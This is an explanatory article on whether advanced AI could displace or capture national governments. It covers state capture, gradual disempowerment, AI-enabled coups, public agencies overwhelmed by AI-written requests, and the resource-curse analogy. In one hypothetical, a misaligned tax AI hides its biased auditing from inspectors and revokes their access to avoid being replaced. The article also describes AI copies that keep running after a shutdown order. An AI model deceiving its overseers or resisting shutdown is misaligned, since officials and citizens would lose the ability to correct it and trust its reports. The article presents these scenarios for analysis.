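# Could advanced AI displace or capture national governments?

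## What would it mean for AI to displace or capture a government?

National governments raise taxes, keep order, settle disputes and pay benefits almost entirely through people, such as ministers, clerks, judges and soldiers. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do a growing share of this work. As governments hand more of it over, control of public decisions could pass from officials who answer to citizens to an AI system, the company that owns it, or a few people who command it. Economists, political scientists and AI researchers disagree about how likely that is, whether officials would resist or assist it, and whether a government could reverse it.

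The idea that AI could displace or capture a government combines two older ideas. The first is that people might one day lose control of intelligent machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with more than 100 expert contributors, notes that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and other founders of computing worried about this. The second comes from Eastern Europe after the fall of the Soviet Union, where some private firms paid officials for laws and regulations that suited them. *Seize the state, seize the day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000), a World Bank working paper, calls the result a "capture economy".

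### States, governments and the authority to decide

A state is a lasting set of institutions: courts, a civil service, police, an army, a tax office. A government is the group of people who currently hold the top posts. R4D, a development organisation where Kaufmann is a senior fellow, illustrates the difference with a story about a palace chef. Journalists asked him how he coped with the changing tastes of so many heads of state, and he replied that "presidents come and go, but the list of dinner guests doesn't change." An interest that has gained influence over the state's institutions can keep it through any number of elections.

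Democracies try to prevent this with a chain of accountability. *State Capture*, a briefing by Saunders and Malone for International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, describes how citizens elect representatives and through them hold the courts, the civil service and the security forces to account. AI matters much more to that chain when it takes over a decision than when it only takes over a task. Calculating a tax bill is a task, and computers have done it for decades without anyone losing power over taxation. Parliament exercises authority when it sets the tax rate, as does an inspector when deciding whether to waive a penalty.

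The usual way to keep authority with people is to put a "human in the loop", an official who reviews and approves each action before the AI system carries it out. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, recommends this for high-stakes decisions. But approval can become a formality. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra effort. The same could happen on a larger scale at the top of government. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, imagine politicians who still pass the laws but rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. An official who signs four hundred recommendations a day may never refuse one, despite having the legal right to do so.

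### Terms

*Displacement* means that AI systems or their owners make the decisions and provide the services that a government used to. For example, a ministry is displaced when it closes its benefits offices and lets a company's AI system rule on claims.

In *state capture*, the institutions of government survive, but an outside interest shapes their decisions for its own benefit. Saunders and Malone give the example of Indonesia, where coal producers must sell part of their output domestically at a set price, but the penalties for refusing are so poorly designed that the rule is easy to break; some researchers suspect the industry's influence. Most capture happens gradually, and outsiders can struggle to tell it from hard-fought party politics or ordinary business dealing. R4D's *State Capture Matters* distinguishes it from corruption as traditionally defined, the abuse of public office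 for private gain, because captors shape the laws and institutions themselves. A firm that gets the tax code written to suit it is engaged in capture, while an inspector who takes a bribe to overlook one tax bill is merely corrupt. Many scholars now count people inside the state as possible captors too.

*Selling out* is a narrower term, for when an individual official knowingly gives up the public's interests in return for private money, office, safety or power. For example, a minister might sign a contract that the state cannot leave, then join the supplier's board a year later. A minister who signs the same contract because of bad advice has made a mistake but has not sold out. The buyer is normally a firm or a faction, though in principle it could be an AI system outside human control.

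Selling out is possible because of the *principal–agent problem*, which arises when someone (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose aims differ and whose conduct is hard to observe. For instance, voters rely on a minister to bargain hard with a supplier but cannot sit in on the meetings. The minister in turn relies on officials, the officials rely on the supplier, and the supplier relies on an AI system whose workings its engineers only partly understand.

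An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out many-step tasks by itself, using software tools and accounts. An agent told to chase unpaid bills, for example, might look up each debtor, write the letters and update the records. An AI system is *misaligned* when its behaviour serves aims its makers and users did not intend. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

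*Model weights* are the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. A ministry that rents AI over the internet doesn't have the weights, so its supplier can cut off its access overnight. *Loss of control* means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it, as when operators order a shutdown but copies keep running on machines they cannot find. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for severe cases, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They also recognise a passive form, in which people come to rely on AI too heavily to govern without it, even though no AI system resists them.

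### Who would hold the power, and how they would get it

In an episode of the animated series *Love, Death & Robots*, a superintelligent yogurt acquires supreme executive power over the United States. Most viewers take the yogurt for an AI that has escaped human control. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, prefers to see it as the human elite that gains new forms of power from the AI revolution. The two readings call for different precautions, because a perfectly obedient AI would remove the first danger but could make the second worse.

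The table separates four possible holders of power. Its columns distinguish sudden from gradual change, and change that everyone can see from change that leaves familiar institutions in place.

| Who ends up with power | Suddenly, in the open | Suddenly, behind intact institutions | Gradually, in the open | Gradually, behind intact institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system acting on its own aims | It locks officials out of public systems | It gains secret command of key systems while officials carry on | Laws grant it one power after another, and no one can take them back | Officials approve its proposals until approval means nothing |
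| The company that owns the AI | It threatens to cut off service and dictates terms | It secretly alters a system the state depends on | The state contracts out one function after another | Favours, jobs and dependence bend the rules its way |
| A few officials | They seize the state with AI in place of loyal troops | They take secret control of security systems while parliament still sits | Statutes widen their powers year by year | They replace staff who might refuse orders with systems that obey |
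| A state apparatus that answers to no one | An emergency decree puts automated offices beyond appeal | A rushed changeover leaves ministers and judges unable to check decisions | Laws abolish human review, office by office | Elections continue, but decisions no longer follow them |

Suppose a tax authority buys an AI system from a private company. That one purchase could lead to any of these rows. In the first year the system drafts replies to taxpayers. By the fifth it chooses which returns to audit, proposes penalties and settles small disputes, and the 600 inspectors who remain, out of 10,000, approve its proposals in batches. Parliament still sets the rates and the courts still hear appeals. If the minister can effectively change how the system picks returns, and an inspector can easily overturn a penalty, then AI has displaced people from much of the authority's work, but people still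 hold the power. Taxpayers might well prefer the new arrangement.

Now suppose the developer trained the system to collect as much money as possible per case. The system stops auditing rich taxpayers who appeal, pursues poorer ones who pay up, and omits this pattern from its reports to the inspectors. The institutions remain intact, but power gradually shifts to a misaligned AI system. The shift would be sudden if the system held administrator accounts and revoked the inspectors' access when they tried to replace it.

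The company could gain power through the same contract even if the software works as designed. It keeps the weights on its own servers, so a week before the filing deadline it could demand new terms and threaten to suspend the service. Carvalho warns that AI companies could use this sort of leverage to launch the equivalent of a national strike against a country. The company could also act more quietly, by offering jobs to the minister's advisers, who then draft a tax exemption for data centres for the next finance bill. That is state capture, and an adviser who drafted the exemption to get the job, knowing what it would cost the public, has betrayed the public for personal gain.

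Suppose AI has replaced a government's 10,000 inspectors, and the president's staff gain direct access to the system and order audits of people who give money to the opposition. At least one of the inspectors would probably have refused or called a newspaper. Replacing police and soldiers in the same way makes possible an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes state power using AI in place of the human supporters it would once have needed.

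The case in the last row can happen without anyone intending it. The minister defers to the tax authority, the authority defers to its software, and the company points out that the ministry chose the targets. Judges cannot follow the reasons for a penalty, so they let it stand. A new party wins an election by promising gentler enforcement, but enforcement does not change. Kulveit and colleagues foresee countries that keep their elections and formal sovereignty even though citizens, and even politicians, no longer control the main decisions. This is the extreme form of what they call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as institutions stop depending on human work.

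The quiet versions of all four would look much the same to a taxpayer, because tax letters would still arrive and the government would still collect revenue. But they would need very different remedies. A misaligned system might be retrained and a bribed adviser prosecuted, but neither step would fix the other problem.

### What AI systems can do in December 2026

The clerical half of the invented case is close to present practice. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, for filling in online forms and updating customer records, and reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes a task. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, a standard that leaves out dealing with other people and with the physical world.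 The models are weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own office work, and in October *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best of them averaged 65% on tasks such as graphic design and research planning. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models tested on Epoch's work, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

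These figures will soon be out of date. The abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR estimates Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators had found most informative, as they disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

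### Three claims, and who holds them

Kulveit and colleagues believe AI could take over the work and authority of national governments through ordinary competition, without any sudden leap in the technology. Carvalho considers the worst version unlikely but worth studying. ARI thinks advanced AI could give the state too much power, weaken it by strengthening its rivals, or improve public services. Some doubters expect AI to resemble earlier waves of automation. Carvalho cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who in 2023 expected AI to lower many people's wages but not to create a world without work. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor on METR's results. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and much of governing is open-ended.

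Another claim is that officials could have reason to trade the public's interests for private gain. Scholars of state capture rarely dispute this in general. Hellman and colleagues documented it in post-communist economies, and Saunders and Malone also point to established democracies, citing Australia's fossil fuel and arms industries as an example. How much AI changes officials' incentives is an open question. Carvalho expects that elites who no longer need other people's labour will have reason to undo reforms such as public education. Saunders and Malone, who are not writing about AI, argue that independent courts, election bodies and anti-corruption commissions can limit opportunities for capture, provided those institutions are not captured first.

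The remaining dispute is whether a government could regain control from an AI system after losing it. Bengio and colleagues report that experts are widely split. Some think losing control could plausibly lead to human extinction, while others think such catastrophes are implausible, because AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, expects that AI would probably kill everyone if it began to improve itself as soon as 2027, though he allows that the companies could stop or that the estimates could be wrong. According to Bengio and colleagues, the two camps disagree about how capable future systems will be, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Of these, governments have the most direct say over deployment. The hypothetical tax authority, for example, could limit its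 system to drafting letters, or it could also let the system freeze bank accounts.

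## How much of a government's work could AI take over?

Government work falls into roughly four grades, by how much a person must still do before the state acts. Suppose a café applies for a food licence. In *advising*, the lowest grade, an AI system tells an official that the kitchen plans resemble those of cafés that later failed inspections, and the official considers this with the other evidence. In *drafting*, the system writes the refusal letter, and the official checks and signs it. In *deciding*, the system refuses the licence, and a person sees the case only if the owner appeals. In *enforcing*, the system also acts against an owner who ignores the refusal, for example by fining the café and taking the money from its bank account.

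These grades rank work by authority, which is a poor guide to difficulty. A simple program could decide to renew a licence for a shop whose papers are in order. Advising a cabinet on energy policy leaves every decision with ministers, but it takes a kind of judgment that AI systems still often lack. A government might therefore let AI decide thousands of small cases long before it trusts AI to write a good strategy paper.

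### Advising and drafting

Governments' most familiar use of AI is for advice. A 2025 study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, analysed 200 uses of AI across 11 government functions, according to CADE's *OECD publishes new report on governing with artificial intelligence in government*. *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), by the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, reported that nearly all OECD governments had adopted AI and that its role was changing. Earlier tools mostly answered questions and supported officials' decisions, whereas AI agents act on the government's behalf, within limits that a person sets.

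The group's members come from governments with different laws and technical capacities, and they write in their own names, not the OECD's. They agree that agents could be valuable to the public and that the technology is developing faster than the arrangements for keeping it safe. The group's task is to work out how governments should use agents in practice, so even well-resourced governments have yet to settle this.

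US federal agencies under President Biden were working on more than 2,000 uses of AI, according to *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025). For instance, the disaster agency FEMA had begun to use AI to help assess damage, and the agency that runs Medicare was using it to look for fraudulent bills. Uses like these are mostly advisory, since someone still has to decide what to do about a suspicious bill.

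The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led in early 2025, reportedly wanted much more. One official told the *Washington Post* that its ultimate aim was to replace "the human workforce with machines." *AI in Government*, by the same two writers on Schneier on Security, found that by September 2025, after Musk had left, DOGE had produced small savings and few successful examples of automation.

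DOGE introduced an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" and planned to use it to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. If lawyers study each rule before abolishing it, such a tool only gives advice. But few agencies could carefully study close to 100,000 rules, and a reviewer who skims them leaves most of the decisions to the software.

### Deciding and enforcing

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has made the boldest promises to let AI make government decisions. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a plan to move half of government sectors and services to AI agents within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the Dubai Media Office. The UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* gives 2028 as the deadline.

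Much of what followed was preparation. In August more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop on using agents for strategy and policy, according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). In October Dubai began a programme to assess hundreds of possible uses in 33 government bodies, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026). The cabinet approved a full strategy only in late November. Two days later, Gokulan reports in *UAE's next AI leap*, the government named the first 17 companies and organisations that will supply the technology. The strategy's targets include training 80,000 federal employees, at least halving the time government operations take, and running at least 90% of the agent systems on secure government infrastructure.

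Half of a government's work is hard to define. Officials have variously promised to convert half of sectors and services, half of operations and tasks, and half of processes. They could meet some of these targets by automating many routine renewals while people still made every contested decision.

Governments in the United Arab Emirates already use AI to handle some services. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement reports that the emirate's service app, TAMM, has 3.8 million users and resolves 95% of requests through AI. A feature called AutoGov renews licences and books medical appointments before users ask. These are the department's own figures, and a "request" could be anything from a question about opening hours to a building permit. In July 2026 the emirate of Ajman renewed a trade licence in a fully automated transaction. The National's *Ajman uses agentic AI to renew trade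 licence in UAE government first* (2026) describes this as a first for the country, so AutoGov's earlier renewals were presumably of other kinds. Emirates 24|7's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) cites both systems as signs that AI is moving from answering questions to performing tasks.

*Agentic AI cuts UAE industrial service processing to five minutes*, in Technical Review Middle East, reports that the industry ministry has connected 19 services to Mira, the federal government's AI assistant, and cut transaction times from five days to five minutes. But according to Gokulan's newspaper, Mira becomes available in March 2027, so the five-minute figure must come from early trials or be a forecast. In *How Agentic AI could reshape government services in Abu Dhabi*, Al Hammadi reports that Deloitte consultants count moving agents beyond individual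 pilot projects among the biggest challenges. Deloitte has little reason to exaggerate that problem, because it has its own government AI products to sell and presented them in Abu Dhabi.

Awarding a public contract takes more judgment than a routine renewal, where the rules leave almost nothing to decide. It involves weighing bids, and large sums depend on the result. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, said he would give this work to Diella, an AI system he presented as a minister in September 2025. He promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible", DW reports.

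Diella had started that January as a chatbot. A decree of 19 September made Rama himself responsible for setting it up and running it, and Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* describes it as "not really part of the government". Eleven months later, Diella was still not evaluating tenders but would do so "eventually", according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW there was no public evidence of the system making decisions on its own.

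Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, an irony that ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) points out. The case also exposes a flaw in Rama's promise, because the people who write the software's instructions and choose what data it receives can still take bribes, even if the software can't.

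Evidence of AI enforcement is even thinner. The National (2026) reported in May that UAE officials had deployed AI agents for tax auditing, technical support and procurement. Audits can lead to penalties, but an agent that manages audits does not necessarily have the power to impose or collect them. Older machines already enforce simple rules. For example, speed cameras trigger fines. An AI system that judged a disputed case and then seized the money would be a much larger step, and neither the UAE nor Albania has announced such a system.

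### Hammond's prediction: slow governments shrink

Governments could lose work to AI without ever delegating any. Samuel Hammond explains how in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), an essay published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. He starts from transaction costs, the time and money people spend finding information, striking bargains and checking that others keep them. Cities licensed taxis partly because passengers could not tell whether a stranger's car was safe or the fare was fair. Apps such as Uber and Lyft addressed both problems with ratings and automatic pricing. Hammond estimates that taxis' share of trips in markets like New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years. In his view, power over the market passed from a public commission to private platforms.

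He expects AI to do the same to many other public functions. Private organisations can take advantage of AI sooner because they can change their rules quickly and turn away anyone who objects. A comedy club can confiscate phones, and an employer can monitor its staff second by second, because people who dislike the rule can leave. A government has to respect rights that a club does not, and in the United States, procurement rules, court challenges, the Senate filibuster and union protests would also delay any reform of the civil service.

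AI also gives people new ways to do harm, such as easy impersonation and automated hacking, so the public needs more protection just as agencies fall behind. Those who can afford it buy security, schooling and dispute resolution from private providers. Slow governments then break up or keep only a few core tasks. Hammond's timeline for the United States assumes that the government changes little or not at all.

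| Period | Outside government | Inside government |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–2027 | AI produces most of what is on the internet, and firms automate paperwork | States rush to nationalise computing and telecoms infrastructure |
| 2028–2031 | AI matches people at most tasks, and office jobs disappear | AI lobbyists flood Congress, which passes reforms that are too timid |
| 2032–2035 | Three people with teams of AIs can build a billion-dollar company | Tax audits collapse, lawsuits swamp the courts, and disputes move to private AI judges |
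| 2036–2039 | General-purpose robots spread, and neighbourhoods buy their own drones | Families leave public schools, and the federal government becomes a web of contracts |
| After 2040 | Some individuals are as powerful as today's large corporations | Cities turn into company towns, and strong states conquer failed neighbours |

Hammond expects governments to shrink if they don't adapt. He thinks high-trust countries with ministerial systems will reform their civil services, and that some will become open societies with strong electronic government, as in Estonia.

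Some of this contracting out has already begun. In 2021 a senior executive of Palantir, a data-analysis company, said it aimed to become the "central operating system" of the US government. Veitch (2025) writes in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that the company is steadily achieving this. But what happened later in the taxi example weakens the prediction. In 2018 New York capped the number of ride-hailing cars and set minimum pay for their drivers. The city was slow to act, but it regained a good deal of control over the market.

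Private replacement also depends on customers who can pay. A company may profit from selling security to a rich suburb, but not from paying disability benefit to people without money. If the state stopped paying that benefit, it would probably disappear. Hammond's argument is strongest for services that people already buy privately when they can, such as schooling and arbitration.

### The opposite prediction, and the narrow corridor between them

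AI also reduces the state's need for staff. Governments have always needed a great many people to watch a whole population, but ARI warns that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that rivals or exceeds people at virtually every task of governing, would let a state monitor and assess almost limitless amounts of surveillance data.

AI could also make the state much more obedient to whoever runs it. New presidents can sign sweeping orders, but Schneier and Sanders point out that these often have no real effect until they change what civil servants do. Civil servants have some discretion, and most outlast the president. If AI systems did their jobs, a leader could change a single instruction to make a welfare programme favour one group, and could just as easily direct tax inspections towards a company or away from it. Schneier and Sanders accept that a newly elected government could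 use the same power to carry out its voters' wishes quickly.

Hammond also takes this danger seriously and counts police states among the possible outcomes after 2040. He later combined the two predictions with Justin Bullock and Séb Krier in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025). They argue that free societies live in a narrow corridor between despotism and anarchy, an idea they share with the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. AI could push a country into either. If the state adopts AI without safeguards, it may become too powerful for its citizens to restrain. If criminal networks, rogue companies or hostile foreign powers adopt it while public institutions lag behind, the state loses authority.

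Protecting against one danger can worsen the other. Rapid adoption keeps the tax office from falling behind tax avoiders, but it also gives the government new powers before courts and legislatures have learned to check them. Summarising the paper for ARI, Bullock compares managing both dangers to walking a high wire. He recommends that governments protect privacy and make decisions auditable when they adopt AI, and that they use scenario exercises to rehearse how they would govern if advanced AI were everywhere.

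A country could leave the corridor on both sides at once. Its police might use AI to track every protester while its courts take six years to hear a contract dispute. Which danger is greater depends on whether AI makes people easier to control more quickly than it makes the state easier to evade or do without. The answer may well differ between agencies, since watching a crowd and resolving a lawsuit are very different work.

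Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, doubts that adopting AI makes a state stronger. The law sorts conduct into legal and illegal, and punishes the people or companies responsible. When a company copies millions of books to train a model, a court can rule on whether that was legal. But an autonomous AI agent is not a legal person and does not fear punishment, so in Veitch's view its actions are neither legal nor illegal. He calls this "a-legality". He thinks a state that builds such systems into its basic functions weakens its own authority, and that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable as democracies.

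However, a court can hold the owner liable instead of punishing the machine, as it does when a dog bites someone or a car's brakes fail. This works as long as the court can find an owner who can stop the system. Veitch cites software agents that manage their own money on blockchains, which are shared ledgers with no central operator. His argument is much harder to answer for those agents, but they are very different from Abu Dhabi's licensing systems.

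### When AI swamps a public service

Hammond expected AI-assisted citizens and companies to overwhelm agencies and courts, and researchers can already examine this part of his prediction. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) provides evidence on it. Its second author is Lewis Hammond, not the Hammond who made the prediction. The paper defines "agentic flooding" as an AI-caused surge in the number or complexity of requests that substantially strains a service.

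The researchers used an AI model to search for such surges in 12 countries, across 13 areas of government from tax to immigration. The model proposed 2,288 candidate services. A service counted as a case if AI could plausibly make requests to it easier, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or other reputable source attributed the change to AI. A human reviewer checked every final case. Only 84 services passed, across 11 jurisdictions, and in 58 of these cases the source was a government official.

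The cases range widely. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI-written claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025, and some submissions there ran to more than 4,000 pages. People in Brazil have applied for disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. In the United States, organised groups have submitted challenges to voter rolls in bulk. Most cases, though, involve ordinary people acting in good faith, who can now write legal complaints that once required a lawyer. In 87% of cases, AI only produced cheap, legally sophisticated text, and people did the rest by hand. The researchers found no sign yet of AI agents navigating government websites.

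The pressure on courts has therefore come before the early 2030s, when Hammond expected it, but the collapse has not happened. Schmitz and colleagues describe the effects so far as moderate, with overworked staff and calls for bigger budgets, and consider acute operational collapse unlikely. Governments responded explicitly in 56% of cases. In 21 cases they introduced their own AI tools, for example to detect fake medical certificates, and in 14 they made applying harder. Australia considered charging for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked submissions to a public consultation from certain internet addresses.

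The study is a weak test in some respects. It can't show that AI caused the surges, and some began before ChatGPT was released in 2022. Only 25 cases include figures over several years. The researchers collected only surges, so we also can't tell from the data how many services came under no strain. Chatbots that write letters are also a mild version of the AI agents Hammond has in mind, which would file claims, chase replies and appeal refusals without getting tired.

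A public institution can cope with a surge in demand and still end up doing less of what it was set up to do. A fee or a compulsory appointment is quick to introduce and has controlled earlier surges, but it mostly deters people who are poor or bad with computers. A claimant who can't pay a new court fee will either give up or, if the opponent is rich enough to cover the cost, go to private arbitration.

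AI could also strain benefit budgets. Many governments set these budgets assuming that some eligible people will never apply. The British benefits ministry, for example, bases its budgets on past take-up. If AI helps nearly everyone apply, the government has to find more money or cut what it pays each person. Schmitz and colleagues would prefer governments to prepare by redesigning services and linking them to digital identity systems, but they expect fees and other obstacles to become the default because such projects can take years.

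### Why adoption could be slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a well-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish what a technology can do from what organisations do with it. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and working methods around electric motors. To use AI, offices will similarly have to rewrite procedures, retrain staff and settle who is to blame for mistakes. They are likely to proceed more carefully when the stakes are higher.

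So far, most governments fit this description. Nearly all the AI tools that Schmitz and colleagues found were limited to a single step in a process. DOGE had strong political backing and wide freedom to use agencies' data, but it automated little. The UAE is the most likely exception, but it has yet to carry out most of its plan.

Schmitz and colleagues note that laws also often prevent governments from automating decisions, and that rights to an explanation can rule out systems whose reasoning nobody can trace. A German amendment that took effect in 2017 allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a specific law permitted it and the official would have had no discretion. Under such a rule, software could renew the café's licence but could not judge a doubtful application. Legislatures can relax these limits, however, and in some countries that takes little more than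 a cabinet decision. Legal limits will slow AI most where courts are already strong, and where people also have the best chance of correcting its mistakes.

The sceptics can also point to Epoch AI's November test, in which every model fell short of the standard for an employee. But the test was of research work, which is closer to what a ministry's policy unit does than to what a licensing office does. Schmitz and colleagues think much government work is well suited to AI agents, because agencies usually write their rules down in full. Epoch's result is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon replace senior advisers, but it is much less relevant to clerks who process renewals.

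Hammond's prediction begins with governments adopting AI slowly, so their slowness is not really an objection to it. To refute him, the sceptics would need to show that everyone else will be slow too. This seems likely for private courts and schools, which have to rework their own procedures and win over customers. But someone who wants help with a forty-page benefits appeal needs only a chatbot. About 1% of requests to Google's Gemini already concern dealings with government, according to research that Schmitz and colleagues cite.

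## Would governments still need their citizens?

A café owner gives the state much more than her licence fee. She and her staff pay tax, she follows most food-safety rules without an inspector watching, and her son might serve in the army. A government that mistreats millions of people like her loses money, recruits and cooperation, so it has practical reasons to look after them even when the next election is years away. AI could weaken those reasons by doing the work of the café's staff, the inspector and the soldier.

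Kulveit and colleagues base their argument about states on governments' need for their citizens. Citizens influence governments deliberately by voting, protesting and going to court. They also influence governments without trying, because officials can't run a country whose people refuse to work, pay taxes or obey. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unintended influence may matter more, and that people underrate it because nobody has ever lived in a state without it.

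Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in tracing inclusive government to rulers' need for taxes and soldiers. Rulers had to pay for schools to get a skilled workforce, and to offer ordinary people some political rights to get a motivated army. Even autocrats felt this pressure. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under authoritarian rule, which Kulveit and colleagues think helped turn both into democracies about two generations later.

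Workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century. If AI systems did most of the work, most of that money would go to whoever owned them, and the government would have to collect most of its taxes from those owners. A healthier or better-educated population would then add little to its revenue.

Governments also depend on the people who carry out their orders, and AI could reduce that dependence. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, as a tax inspector might, and they can also turn on a government that abuses their families. Automated forces would remove both restraints. Judges and clerks use discretion when they apply a harsh law, while an AI system might apply it exactly as written. Tax offices rely on most people paying willingly because they cannot audit everyone. Cheap surveillance would make governments less dependent on that willingness, and it would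 help police break up protests before they grew.

Kulveit and colleagues think governments would have ordinary reasons to replace people with AI. A country that kept people in jobs that AI did better could fall behind its rivals. AI staff would probably cost less in the long run, and they wouldn't take bribes or build up power of their own as long as the government controlled them.

Life could even improve for a while. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which crime falls, services get better and people grow richer, but citizens gradually lose the ability to change what their government does. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to keep basic freedoms, or to afford land and energy that AI-run businesses also want.

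History only partly supports this argument. Tsarist Russia taxed and conscripted its peasants for centuries without giving them a real say in government, so a state can depend heavily on people and still ignore them. People can also keep rights long after the original reason for granting them has gone. A better test would be to look at governments that no longer needed their people's money, as has happened in several oil-rich states.

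### The intelligence curse

In April 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named the economic part of this argument the "intelligence curse". The name adapts the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow slowly and govern badly. Many such countries are rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxes on their people's work.

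Drago and Laine think advanced AI will be more like oil than like the steam engine. Steam engines made workers more productive, so factory owners and governments wanted more skilled workers. Oil takes a lot of capital but few workers to extract, and a handful of companies and states control most of it. AI that could replace human labour would have the same features, and a government funded by it would get no return from spending money on its people.

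Drago and Laine use the example of teachers to answer the common objection that some jobs will survive because customers prefer humans. Most parents would probably still want a human teacher for their children, but a government that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for one.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money, and would conclude that the curse had taken hold if governments came to rely on AI companies as heavily as Saudi Arabia relies on oil. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil, while taxes on companies provided 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022.

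Oil wealth can weaken a government's incentive to serve its citizens, and some writers expect advanced AI to weaken it further. An oil state still needs engineers, soldiers and clerks, and its rulers have a reason to develop other industries because they know the oil may run out or lose its value. Neither limit would apply to a state with advanced AI and robots. No oil state has ever managed without human soldiers and officials, so the record of oil states tests only whether governments neglect citizens whose taxes they don't need.

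### What oil did to democracy

Specialists on the Middle East had long blamed oil for the region's lack of democracy, but nobody had carefully tested the idea across the world. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested it with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its reliance on oil by the value of its fuel exports as a share of the economy. He then estimated how that reliance related to democracy five years later, allowing for income, religion, OECD membership and the state's earlier democracy score.

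A state as reliant on oil as Kuwait, whose fuel exports equalled 46% of its economy, scored about 1.5 points lower on democracy as a result. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. Farming employs many more people for the same value of exports, and most of the proceeds go to private growers. The contrast fits the idea that income harms democracy when a government can collect it without most citizens' help.

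The evidence that taxes explain this is weaker. Ross found that states were more democratic if they raised more of their revenue from ordinary taxes, but allowing for this reduced oil's estimated effect on democracy by only 17%. His measure also counted taxes on company profits as ordinary taxes, so a state that lived on taxing AI companies would have looked like a normal taxpaying democracy in his data, not like Kuwait. Ross also cites the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever produced demands for democracy, though it had produced revolts.

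Countries like Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, and some of those differences could explain the result. When Ross controlled for whatever was distinctive about the Arabian Peninsula, oil's estimated effect fell by about 60% but remained statistically significant. In a footnote, he reports a stricter test that used fixed effects to compare each country only with itself at other times, and it found no significant effect of oil.

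Haber and Menaldo (2011) based their challenge, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, on comparisons of this kind, using data going back to 1800. Andersen and Ross (2014) summarize the results in *The Big Oil Change*. Haber and Menaldo plotted the histories of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals and judged that only eight fitted the resource curse. In 19 countries democracy tended to rise with resource income, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. In their main statistical test, of 163 countries, higher oil income was associated with more democracy.

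Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They point out that most of those two centuries contain no useful information about oil. Before 1918 no country produced $100 worth of oil per person a year, in 2007 dollars, and only four did as late as 1949. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments across the developing world nationalised their oil industries. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

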